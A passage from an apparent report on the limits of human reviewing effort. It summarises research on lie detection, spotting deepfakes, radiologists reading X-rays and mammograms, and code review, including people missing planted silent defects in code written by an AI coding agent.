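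Courses of 20 minutes or less produced no gain, those of 21 to 60 minutes produced a gain of 0.39, and longer ones produced a gain of 0.49. The gain appears to grow with training time after an initial delay, although only three experiments tested courses longer than an hour, and the courses differed in more than length. Effects were also smaller in unpublished experiments than in published ones (0.20 against 0.37), so the true benefit of a typical course may be somewhat lower than the average.

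### The objection that laboratory lies carry low stakes

The psychologist Paul Ekman and others have argued that laboratory lies are unusually hard to detect because the liars have little at stake, as when a student lies to an experimenter about liking a film. They argue that liars with a lot to lose feel guilt and fear that give them away. If that is right, the 54% accuracy found in laboratory studies is a poor guide to how well people detect lies in police interviews.

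Bond and DePaulo could test this in part, because twenty studies had deliberately varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, for example by offering a reward. In those studies, lies were easier to tell from truths when speakers were motivated, but only by 0.17 standard deviations. When Bond and DePaulo compared whole studies with one another, even that small advantage disappeared, with judges scoring 53.4% for unmotivated speakers and 53.9% for motivated ones. Motivated speakers did look less honest whether or not they were lying, perhaps because honest people with a lot at stake can look nervous too. Viewers of silent video believed 54% of unmotivated speakers and only 47% of motivated ones.

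Researchers have also studied lies told by murderers, lies told during criminal interrogations and lies between lovers. Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy stayed within a few points of 50% in these cases too. The literature is therefore not limited to trivial lies, but it doesn't establish how well people detect the most serious ones, because the rewards in most experiments are modest and researchers seldom know for certain who was lying in a real case.

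A more important limitation for anyone designing oversight seems to be that the judges had to decide on the spot, without looking anything up, asking a follow-up question or waiting to see what happened. When people describe how they discovered a lie in ordinary life, they say that it took days, weeks or months, and that they found physical evidence or heard from someone else. They rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. The experiments show that experience adds little and training adds something when people judge a speaker's words and manner. They provide almost no evidence about how well people detect lies when they can research what they were told, so interviewing methods that use evidence belong with the alternatives in "What to use when more human effort will not help".

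### Deepfakes and the meaning of "at chance"

A deepfake is a picture, recording, video or text that an AI has generated to pass as real. Here too the experimenter has a perfect answer key. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The preprint of their analysis, *As good as chance*, gives these averages:

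| Medium | Results pooled | Average accuracy | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% |

Diel and colleagues describe people as performing "at chance" in all four media, although people scored above 50% in each. "At chance" here means that the confidence interval includes 50%, so the data do not rule out guessing, but they do not rule out much better performance either. The interval for audio, for example, runs from 38% to 83%. To show that people are guessing, the interval would have to be narrow and centred on 50%.

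*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 51 experiments on still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants. It found an average accuracy of 56.1% and concluded that people perform above chance. The earlier analysis reached the opposite conclusion from almost the same figure, 55.5%. A designer should therefore look at the percentage and its interval, and neither percentage is high enough to justify relying on a single viewer.

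Like judges of lies, people seem to lean toward accepting what they see. Stockner and colleagues found higher accuracy on real faces than on fake ones. Diel and colleagues also used odds ratios to estimate that people had a 39% chance of spotting a deepfake. That could fit with an overall accuracy of 55.5% if people recognised about 72% of the genuine items, since the average of 39% and 72% is 55.5%.

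Both analyses found higher accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection, at 65.1% across all media in the first and 62.2% for faces in the second. These figures don't show how much the help achieved, because those experiments may happen to have used easier fakes. The 65.1% also combines training with two kinds of help that don't require more effort from viewers, namely showing them an AI's opinion and altering the video so that its faults stand out. To isolate the effect of effort, we need experiments that randomly assigned similar people to different kinds of effort.

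### Tips, examples and practice

Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, randomly assigned 280 people to four groups. One group got no help. Another looked at 20 examples of fake faces. A third read about ten common faults, such as mismatched earrings and distorted text in the background, and the last group read the same advice and saw a reminder of it under every picture. Everyone then judged whether 20 faces were real or fake. The faces were drawn from a pool of 50 real photographs and 50 fakes made by StyleGAN2, a widely available image generator. The last column below gives d′, calculated from each group's average rates.

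| Group | Fakes recognised | Real faces recognised | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 52% | 68% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 20 examples | 62% | 60% | 61% | 0.55 |
| Advice, once | 62% | 66% | 64% | 0.72 |
| Advice with reminders | 69% | 60% | 64% | 0.76 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. Looking at examples made viewers more suspicious. They caught ten percentage points more of the fakes, but their accuracy on real faces fell by almost as much, so d′ hardly changed. Advice also made people call more faces fake, but their d′ was higher, which might mean that they had learned to tell fake faces from real ones better.

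The experiment was too small to show whether advice with reminders helps. Overall accuracy rose by 4.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to +9.7. That range includes no effect, but it also includes a gain of nearly ten points, which would be well worth a page of tips.

People's explanations of their verdicts suggest why the advice did not help more. The fault they mentioned most often was an accessory that made no sense, but they mentioned it almost as often when they wrongly called a real face fake as when they correctly identified a fake. They mentioned odd clothing fabric and mismatched earrings less often, but these usually led to the right answer. A shorter list of faults to look for might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one.

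A larger experiment gives clearer evidence about tips for spotting fake videos. Somoray and Miller (2023), in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, showed 454 people 20 ten-second clips and told them in advance that half were fake, which was true. About half of the participants first read ten tips from the MIT Media Lab, such as checking whether the skin looked too smooth. People with the tips were right 61% of the time and people without them 60%. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −1 to +4 points, so a team that needed a gain of at least 5 points could drop the tips. However, the researchers recruited through social media, where some participants posted their own tips in the comments, so a few people in the comparison group may have had help too.

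Practice looks more promising than reading tips. Bray and colleagues describe two experiments that Nightingale and Farid ran with StyleGAN2 faces. In the first, 315 people were right 48.2% of the time. In the second, 219 people took a short tutorial on common faults in these pictures and got feedback after each answer, and they were right 59.0% of the time. That is a larger gain than tips alone have produced. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, and they added the tutorial and feedback together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tutorial, the feedback or existing differences between the groups.

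*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of fakes that imitate real people. Attempts to improve detection had mixed results. Written tips made no difference in two studies, but people improved in a third, where the tips came with feedback after every judgment. Short courses with example videos also raised accuracy compared with no course. Warning labels made people doubt genuine videos as well as fake ones, much as the Bad News Game did with posts. These results fit the idea that people can learn to spot particular faults if they practise on examples and find out when they are wrong, but reading a description of the faults is much less effective.

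The evidence for this is still thin. Only two of the experiments in that review measured the same people before and after, and none checked people again later. Later checks matter because training gains can fade, as they had after six months in the *BMJ* trial of peer reviewers. Feedback helps with deepfakes but has done little for lie detection, possibly because older deepfakes contained visible faults that people could learn to spot, while most lies leave few signs in a person's behaviour.

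### Pay, time and confidence

Köbis and colleagues (2021) tested whether people would detect fake videos better if they had more reason to try. They paid some participants for correct answers and had others read about the harm that deepfakes can do. Neither group did better than a comparison group, and overall accuracy was 57.6%. This shows that paying a bonus is not a reliable way to improve accuracy, which agrees with what Beck and colleagues found with reviewers of emissions data. But according to Bray and colleagues, neither treatment made people report being more motivated. If the payment didn't make anybody try harder, the experiment can't show that trying harder is useless.

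Researchers have tested the effect of viewing time less thoroughly. In Somoray and Miller's experiment, people could replay the clips as often as they liked, and they spent an average of 35 seconds on each. Those who spent longer were no more accurate, and neither were those who clicked more often on the page. Groh and colleagues found that slower viewers did worse. But viewers in both studies chose their own pace, so these results have the same weakness as the reviewers' logs in the previous section. A trial that randomly assigned 10, 30 or 90 seconds to each clip would be easy to run and more informative.

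Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In Bray and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their confidence at 6.8 on a nine-point scale, and the more confident participants were no more accurate than the rest. Among those who received no help, confidence in a particular answer was also essentially unrelated to whether that answer was correct. The relation was slightly stronger, but still weak, among those who had received examples or advice.

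Accuracy on individual faces ranged from 30% to 85%, and most viewers were wrong about one in five faces or so. They were nearly as confident about those faces as about the easy ones. A team that decides by majority vote will often get such faces wrong by a comfortable margin.

Participants in Somoray and Miller's study were overconfident about individual clips but underestimated their total score. After each clip, they said on average that they were 74% sure of their answer, although they were right only 61% of the time. At the end, they guessed that they had judged about 10 of the 20 clips correctly, which was too low. The two questions used different scales, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a manager who asks reviewers after a shift how well they did could get a modest answer from people who were overconfident about each case.

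### When the generator changes

Most tips for spotting deepfakes describe the faults of particular software. StyleGAN2 often produced mismatched earrings, and Bray and colleagues built their advice around such faults. The clips in Somoray and Miller's experiment came from a dataset published in 2020. A newer generator may not make the same mistakes. A viewer trained to look for them would then find nothing wrong with its pictures, and might be more willing to accept them because she had checked.

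Older studies show how much detection depends on the method of forgery. In one that Somoray and colleagues reviewed, people recognised 91% of videos in which one person's face had replaced another's, but only 53% of those in which software had matched a real person's lips to new words. In another, viewers noticed something odd in 83% of poor-quality face swaps and 44% of better ones. Both studies suggest that skill with one kind of fake may not carry over to another, although neither trained people on one generator and tested them on its successor.

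Most of the evidence is also older than the generators now in use. Somoray and colleagues searched for studies up to December 2023, and they warn that their findings may not hold for newer techniques. *As good as chance* includes studies found up to October 2024. The fakes behind the percentages in this section were therefore probably easier to recognise than those a forger can make at the end of 2026. It remains unclear whether practice with feedback still helps people detect current fake images, voices and videos, or whether the cues they learn from one generator work on the next.

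A team that relies on people to spot deepfakes can test for itself whether training them on older fakes helps them detect newer ones, because it can make as many fakes as it needs. It could train half of its reviewers on fakes from last year's generator, then test everyone on fakes from both that generator and a current one, mixed with plenty of genuine material. If the trained reviewers outperform the others only on the old fakes, they have learned to spot faults that no longer occur. The team would then have to retrain them for every new generator or rely on evidence other than a picture's appearance, such as a secure record of where it came from.

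## Reading X-rays and mammograms

Radiologists are much better at finding disease in X-rays than most people are at spotting lies or deepfakes. They find a surprising amount of it in the first few seconds, and extra viewing time then helps less and less. Their accuracy levels off well above chance, but they still miss some cancers however long they look.

### From a glance to unlimited time

Kundel and Nodine showed experienced radiologists X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too short a time to search the picture. The radiologists noticed about 70% of the abnormalities, with a d′ of about 1. At that d′, someone who flags 70% of abnormal X-rays also flags nearly a third of normal ones, so a glance cannot replace a proper reading.

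*Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues, 2022) compared 16 radiologists with 18 final-year medical students. After seeing an X-ray for 200 milliseconds, the radiologists were clearly better than chance and the students were guessing. With 500 milliseconds, the radiologists' d′ rose to about 1.5, while the students were still not reliably better than chance. The radiologists did worse when the X-rays were upside down, and the extra 300 milliseconds did not help them with those images. They seem to have learned what a whole chest normally looks like, which is consistent with each of them having examined more than 10,000 X-rays.

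Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (*Lung lesions*, 1988) tested what longer viewing adds by showing four observers chest X-rays from 40 patients with subtle lung cancers, 40 with obvious ones and 40 healthy people. Viewing time was a quarter of a second, one second, four seconds or unlimited. The results below assume a false-alarm rate of 20%, and the d′ values are calculated from these rates.

| Viewing time | Subtle cancers found | d′ | Obvious cancers found | d′ |
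|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 30% | 0.3 | 70% | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 74% | 1.5 | 98% | 2.9 |

More time clearly helped, especially with subtle cancers. But even with no time limit, observers missed 26% of the subtle cancers, and the miss rate depends on how many false alarms a clinic will accept. With the same d′ and a false-alarm rate of 10%, they would have missed about 42%.

Detection was considerably worse when viewing time fell below four seconds. In another of Oestmann's experiments, described by Bilalić and colleagues, three readers' sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.8 after a quarter of a second to about 1 after one second, but was no higher with four seconds or unlimited time.

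Results for mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, are similar. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) had 19 radiologists judge the same 60 cases twice, once after half a second and once in their usual way. The chance that a radiologist would rate a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random normal one was 77% after half a second and 90% when they viewed the cases as usual. Guessing would give 50%.

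The two ratings were almost unrelated for the cancer cases. Multiplying them together gave a score that was about 3% more accurate, on average, than the normal reading alone. A first impression may therefore contain information that a radiologist loses on closer inspection, although combining any two imperfect ratings can also cancel out some of their errors.

Because researchers controlled the viewing time in these experiments, the gains are good evidence that the first seconds matter. They are weaker evidence about the effect of much longer viewing, because observers given "unlimited" time stopped when they wanted to. Those observers might have gained little by continuing. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, reports that people who viewed a chest X-ray for more than ten seconds covered more of it than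 a computer scanning at random, but the wider coverage had no significant effect on how many nodules they found.

### Why recorded reading times mislead

*Association between time spent interpreting, level of confidence, and accuracy* (Carney, Bogart and colleagues, 2012) recorded how long 119 radiologists spent on 11,484 readings of test mammograms. Each additional minute was associated with a 12% higher chance of flagging a cancer that was present. When radiologists were very confident in their verdict, each additional minute was also associated with a 42% higher chance of wrongly flagging a healthy woman, though this association was weaker when they were less confident.

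Suppose that these ratios show the actual effect of an extra minute, and that a very confident radiologist now finds 80% of cancers and flags 10% of healthy women. If she reads mammograms from 1,000 women, 8 of whom have cancer, an extra minute on each case would take nearly 17 hours in total. She would find about 0.8 more cancers and raise about 42 more false alarms, which would be a poor result for that much time.

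But the extra viewing time may not have caused either effect. The radiologists spent longer on cases with significant findings. Someone who notices a suspicious patch will naturally look at it for longer and be more likely to flag it, whether or not it is cancer. Both ratios could arise this way even if the additional looking changed no verdicts. The researchers randomly assigned radiologists to sets of cases, but they did not randomly assign viewing times.

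Difficulty can distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because the radiologists also spent longer when they were unsure. Skill can do the same. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, readers with more specialist experience were quicker and more accurate. A hospital that compared its fast readers with its slow ones might conclude that reading faster improves accuracy, when the fast readers had more experience.

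### Long looks and wrong decisions

Eye-tracking can show whether readers miss a lesion because they never look at it or because they look and decide wrongly. In *Time-dependent observer errors in pulmonary nodule detection*, Manning, Barker-Mill and colleagues (2006) tracked the eyes of eight radiologists, eight radiographers and eight first-year radiography students as they searched 120 chest X-rays for nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. There was no time limit, yet the radiologists missed more than 40% of the nodules. This count is strict because they had to mark the right place as well as recognise that something was wrong.

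When viewers correctly dismissed a harmless spot, they usually did so within about a second, and never after looking at it for more than three seconds. They tended to look longer at the nodules they wrongly dismissed, for up to 4.75 seconds among radiologists and 8 seconds among students. *Detection or decision errors?*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that viewers looked at most of the nodules in its test. Giving viewers more time to search the rest of the image would not correct mistakes like these.

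The long looks probably did not cause the mistakes. A real nodule is more likely than normal tissue to hold a viewer's attention, so a viewer who studies a spot for several seconds and then dismisses it has quite likely missed a nodule. Manning and colleagues suggest telling readers that a feature that holds their attention for more than two seconds is probably not harmless.

Reading time can also help identify cases that need another look. Saunders and Samei (2006), in *Improving mammographic decision accuracy by incorporating observer ratings with interpretation time*, asked experienced radiologists to judge 400 sections of mammograms, most containing simulated lesions. The radiologists took longer over wrong decisions, and the researchers used this to build a model that flagged doubtful cases. In flagged cases, median accuracy was 13% lower than in the others for detecting lesions and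 16% lower for classifying them.

Nodine and colleagues used a system that highlighted the places on a chest X-ray where a reader had looked for a long time, then showed them to the reader again. This increased detection of nodules by 14%. The second look also took extra time, but the reader spent it on the places where a mistake was most likely.

### Stopping after the first finding

Radiologists sometimes find one abnormality and miss another that they would have noticed if it had been the only one. They call this *satisfaction of search*. The name comes from a 1960s theory that a radiologist who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking.

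The first test of that theory did not support it. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1991), ten observers read chest X-rays with and without an added artificial nodule. The nodule made them less accurate at detecting the real abnormalities, but they spent as long on images with two lesions as on images with one or none. In a typical 46-second reading, they found the artificial nodules after an average of 18 seconds and the real abnormalities after 25, and made false alarms at 33. Late in a long search, readers may therefore start to see abnormalities that are not there.

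A later study of chest CT scans, which show the body as a series of slices, helps explain how total time can stay the same. Readers spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices containing an added nodule and about 12 seconds less on the others, so the total hardly changed.

Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, found stronger evidence of early stopping by having people search for faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5% of the hard-to-see faces when these appeared alone, but only 50% when the picture also contained an easy one. When they missed the hard face, they stopped searching after about 21 seconds if they had found an easy one and about 32 seconds if they had found nothing. Among 60 people without medical training, those who searched longer after finding an easy face found more of the hard ones.

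More time might help here, provided that people spend it on the rest of the image, although the researchers used forest scenes rather than X-rays and did not make anyone search for longer. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review of errors in reading mammograms, recommends surveying the whole image systematically before concentrating on the main finding. The reviewers checking figures from company reports could do the same, since a table with one wrong figure may well contain another.

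### Time on a case and time on a shift

A radiologist can spend longer on each image or work longer without a break, and accounts of a large British trial have made the two easy to confuse. Imaging Technology News' *U.K. study investigates whether mammogram readers become less accurate* (2016) opened with the words "Longer time spent by film readers interpreting screening mammograms" and reported that this had not reduced cancer detection. A reader could easily think that the researchers had tested longer looks at each mammogram.

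In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether the order in which people read mammograms matters. The study included 46 English screening centres, 360 readers and mammograms from 1,194,147 women. Two people read each woman's mammograms (see "When more judges help and when they do not"), in batches of typically about 35 cases. If both read a batch in the same order and tired as they went, they would be at their worst on the same women. The researchers randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order by both people or in opposite orders, which were meant to ensure that at least one reader was fresh for every case.

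Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to +0.04 percentage points. Reversing the order probably didn't help because there was little fatigue to correct. Over 40 cases, an individual reader's cancer detection rate did not fall, although the share of women whom that reader wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

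*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) is a later analysis of the same data that followed readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of cancers they found stayed about the same, while their recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that would mean 28,400 fewer recalls a year. The readers' average time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55.

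Most of this looks like a change in response bias, since readers became less willing to recall women but their d′ did not change noticeably. They probably missed few additional cancers because they were recalling many women with only minimal signs of disease at the start of a session. A similar study in Norway, where readers work faster, found that over the first 100 cases, cancer detection fell by 5% in relative terms and false alarms fell by 19%.

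By the end of a long session, the English readers spent a quarter less time per case without finding noticeably fewer cancers. This suggests the time they dropped had added little. But the readers chose when to speed up and take breaks, so a manager could not expect the same result from ordering everyone to read 25% faster.

Two hundred cases take most readers a few hours at most, so these results don't show that radiologists can read all day without losing accuracy. Krupinski and colleagues found that radiologists were less accurate at detecting bone fractures after a day of reading than before it. Hanna and colleagues studied almost three million cases at a company that reads scans remotely and found that errors were most frequent about nine hours into a shift.

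### Reading too fast, and what raises the plateau

Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked five radiologists to read at twice their normal speed. Major misses rose from an average of 1.2 to 3.2 in 12 examinations. With so few people, the size of the increase is very uncertain, and one of the five missed less at the faster speed. But together with Oestmann and colleagues' results, the study gives a good reason not to cut reading time just because extra time eventually adds little.

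Researchers have not established a minimum safe reading time, and a single minimum may not make sense, because a reader can spot an obvious tumour in a fraction of a second but may miss a subtle one even after looking for minutes. Making people slow down does not reliably reduce errors either. When Wolfe and colleagues slowed people's responses in a non-medical search for rare targets, error rates did not noticeably change.

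The evidence that training helps is stronger. Five of the radiographers in Manning and colleagues' study took a six-month course in reading chest X-rays, with at least 500 practice cases. Afterwards, their detection rate approached that of the radiologists, and they searched more efficiently, although nobody had taught them how to search. The study had no untrained comparison group over the same six months, but the radiographers' improvement fits with the large gap between radiologists and medical students.

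The number of cases a radiologist reads also seems to matter. In Gandomkar and colleagues' experiment, accuracy in normal viewing differed with years of experience, hours spent reading mammograms and cases read per week, but accuracy after half a second of viewing was not related to any of these. *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023) includes a study of 22 British mammogram readers in which the share of cancers found also varied with reading volume, years in the role and specialisation in breast imaging. As with the journal reviewers, these comparisons do not show how much a reader would improve by reading another thousand cases.

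English screening centres require each reader to examine at least 5,000 cases a year, compare their results with their peers' and take an annual test on cases with known answers. The centres also review cancers that appear between screenings, so that readers can learn from what they missed. The trial did not test this feedback, because every centre already had it. But the feedback gives radiologists a regular chance to find out when they were wrong, which police officers and people who judge whether others are lying often lack. The section "What to use when more human effort will not help" covers how AI can help radiologists.

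## Code review

In code review, programmers read someone else's code to find defects before anyone relies on it. Much of the common advice about how long a review should last comes from one small experiment. The reviewers in it found defects steadily for about an hour and then found very few more, although about a third of the defects remained.

### The first hour

In *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, Dunsmore (2002) gave 41 computer science students up to two hours to inspect about 200 lines of code containing ten defects. The students worked alone, on paper and under exam conditions. On average, each student found about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour, but only another half a defect after that. They stopped after a little under 80 minutes on average, having found between six and seven of the ten.

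Some of this slowdown appears only because some students had already stopped working. But the students worked for an average of at least 17 minutes beyond the first hour, long enough to find nearly two more defects at their earlier pace.

Oram and Wilson (2010) present the result as a general limit in *Making Software*, saying that people's ability to find defects drops sharply after 60 to 90 minutes. SmartBear, which sells code-review software, has published similar limits based on reviews at Cisco. These figures add little independent support because they come from a vendor and describe customers' ordinary work rather than an experiment.

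### Why the students slowed down

Oram and Wilson discuss the drop under the heading "Focus Fatigue". The students may well have been tired, but the experiment cannot show that tiredness slowed them down, because nobody compared them with fresh reviewers.

They were also running out of defects to find. After an hour, about four of the ten were left, and one of those was so subtle that no student ever found it. That leaves nine findable defects, of which the students had found about six. Suppose that each of the other three was as likely to turn up in any given minute as the first six had been. In the next 20 minutes, the students would have found

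3 × (1 − (1/3)^(20/60)) ≈ 0.9

more defects, even if they were not tired at all. If the easier defects had gone first, the number would be lower still, and close to the half a defect that they did find.

This calculation predicts a gradual slowdown from the start, but the students kept up a steady pace for an hour. Their reading order may explain that better, since most worked through the code from top to bottom and so came across new defects at a fairly even rate until the end. Three of the best students found all their defects in a single pass. The drop may therefore have come because students finished the code rather than because they lost concentration. If so, it would come later in a longer file.

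Some of the remaining defects also required information from elsewhere in the program. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood call such defects "delocalised" in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*. The students had the other files but, reading from top to bottom, had little reason to open them. Three delocalised defects were still fairly easy to find because they clashed with a diagram or with common sense. At least half of the students missed each of the others. Ten minutes spent on the right file might reveal defects like these, while rereading the same 200 lines would do little to help.

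To check whether its reviewers are tired, a team could give some of them a new file after an hour of review. If they find defects in it at their usual rate, a break is unlikely to help much.

### More reviewers, more sessions and more minutes

Professional developers took part in a larger experiment at the telecommunications company Lucent. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, followed 88 inspections over 18 months as a team built a real product. In an inspection, reviewers read the code separately and then meet to agree on a list of defects. For each piece of code, typically about 300 lines, the researchers randomly chose:

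- whether a team had one, two or four reviewers;
- whether one team or two inspected the code;
- whether the author had to repair the first team's findings before the second team began.

Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two. Splitting the same number of reviewers into two teams did not help. Fixing defects between sessions brought no reliable gain, and with two-person teams it doubled the typical wait for the final meeting, from about 10 working days to 20. The researchers dropped that combination after only four inspections because it took so long.

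The four-person teams probably still had defects left to find. If they had found nearly all of them, the reviewers' findings should have overlapped heavily, but reviewers rarely found a defect that a colleague had also found. Porter and colleagues suspect that the meetings were partly to blame. Four-person meetings dismissed a larger share of suspected defects than two-person meetings did, and some of the dismissed defects may have been real. The comparison was also small, with 13 inspections by four-person teams and 26 by single two-person teams, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the larger teams. The section "When more judges help and when they do not" discusses how many reviewers to use.

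For every thousand lines of code, a typical inspection at Lucent took about 22 person-hours and found about 12 defects. That is nearly two person-hours per defect, so a manager should not plan on one defect every ten minutes. The Lucent figure includes meetings and the author's time, but much of the difference probably comes from how many defects the code contained. Dunsmore's students had far more to find, with ten defects in 200 lines, or 50 per thousand.

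Neither experiment randomly assigned the number of minutes. Nor did Daun, Manjunath and Brings, in *Review Time as Predictor for the Quality of Model Inspections*, a 2024 experiment in which 200 students checked one-page diagrams of how software should behave. The students took as long as they liked, and 56% of their decisions were correct. The correlation between time and accuracy was 0.03, which is practically nothing. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5:

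| Minutes spent | Inspections | Correct decisions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 151 | 57.6% | 2.7 |
| 5–10 | 159 | 55.3% | 3.3 |
| 10–15 | 108 | 56.2% | 3.7 |
| 15–20 | 44 | 51.8% | 3.8 |
| 20–35 | 28 | 58.5% | 3.8 |
| Over 35 | 7 | 60.5% | 2.1 |

Students who spent 10 to 20 minutes were much surer of their answers than those who spent less than five, but they were no more accurate. This resembles Oskamp's result with case studies. Because the students chose their own times, the table cannot rule out a benefit from longer checking. It does show that a manager cannot tell which reviews are good from how long they took.

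### Experience and the dispute over whether reviews find bugs

In a study reported in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities. No developer found all seven, and the more experienced ones were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. This suggests they differed partly in how readily they reported a problem, as do people who try to detect lies.

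Reviewers' focus may matter more than how long they have been programming. In a later online experiment with 150 people, asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement. So reviewers who seem to have reached their limit in finding security defects may just not have been looking for them.

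Experience with the particular code seems to help as well. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 Microsoft paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, reports that programmers found only 33% of comments on their code useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the program, but 67% by the reviewer's third time reviewing it. Part of the rise may come from teams no longer asking unhelpful reviewers, and a comment can be useful without identifying a defect. Reviews of 20 or more files also drew a smaller share of useful comments.

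The same paper is better known for its claim that reviews often fail to find functional defects, the kind that make a program do the wrong thing. Czerwonka and colleagues base this on reviewers' comments, of which only about 15% pointed to a possible defect and at least half were about keeping the code easy to maintain.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that this percentage is the share of comments that identify defects, not the share of defects that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers leave 100 comments and 15 of them identify real and different defects. The reviewers caught 75% of the defects if the code had 20, but only 10% if it had 150. The share of comments about defects is 15% in both cases, and it would fall if the reviewers added remarks about variable names.

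The objection is correct, but the post's example slightly overstates it. The post assumes an average of four comments per review and concludes that more than half of the reviews would mention a defect. If each comment independently had a 15% chance of mentioning one, the figure would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%.

Measuring a detection rate requires a list of the defects in the code. Dunsmore had one, and his students found about two-thirds of the defects. Reviewers can therefore find bugs, at least in short pieces of code with many defects. However, Dunsmore did not count false alarms. At Lucent, about half of the problems that reviewers noted before the meeting were false alarms, and only 13% were true defects. Most of the rest were about style and maintenance.

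### When an AI wrote the code

An AI coding agent writes and changes code on its own after a person describes the task. Its code may look finished and pass the available tests but still do the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice such errors.

Each of 36 participants used an agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it had a blatant defect, such as returning nothing, which made it fail the automatic checks and triggered a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on when the code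 passed the checks and they were satisfied with it.

People readily noticed the blatant defects, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones, or 39%. Success varied greatly between tasks:

| Silent defect in the agent's code | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored refunds when adding up a bill | 9 of 12 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.8 | 10.1 |
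| Kept a member's first-listed waiting-list request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| Kept a machine's first-listed status, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| Dropped members from the second class they attended | 3 of 12 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.1 | 8.7 |

Confidence barely changed from task to task, even though the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A team that rechecked only the work its reviewers felt unsure about would have missed most of these defects.

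Few people had accepted the code without checking it. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What the person did | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two defects without this kind of targeted check. The biggest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own work. Neither step was likely to help with the billing task, for instance, whereas a person who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen immediately that the total was not zero. In five attempts, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize what it meant.

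People who dealt with a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Participants chose their own pace, and those who found a defect then had to spend time fixing it, so this difference is weak evidence that slowing down helps. People also spent longer on the back-to-back classes than on the refunds, yet did far worse on them. An extra five minutes would probably help someone who used it to test a new requirement much more than someone who ran the same example again.

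The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first solutions had turned out, and one said this made them suspect a trap. Participants did not check more often in the second round, but they recognised more of the defects. Suspicion alone could not have raised the score, because a success required a working repair. Every participant received the feedback, so the improvement might come from the feedback, from practice or from both.

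A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result needs repeating with more people before anyone designs a review process around it.

Skill in the programming language seemed to help. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The tasks were small and the defects were planted, and at least one participant admitted to trying less hard because little was at stake. Reviewers of real products may be more careful, but they have much more code to understand.

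### Too much code, or too little gain from reading it

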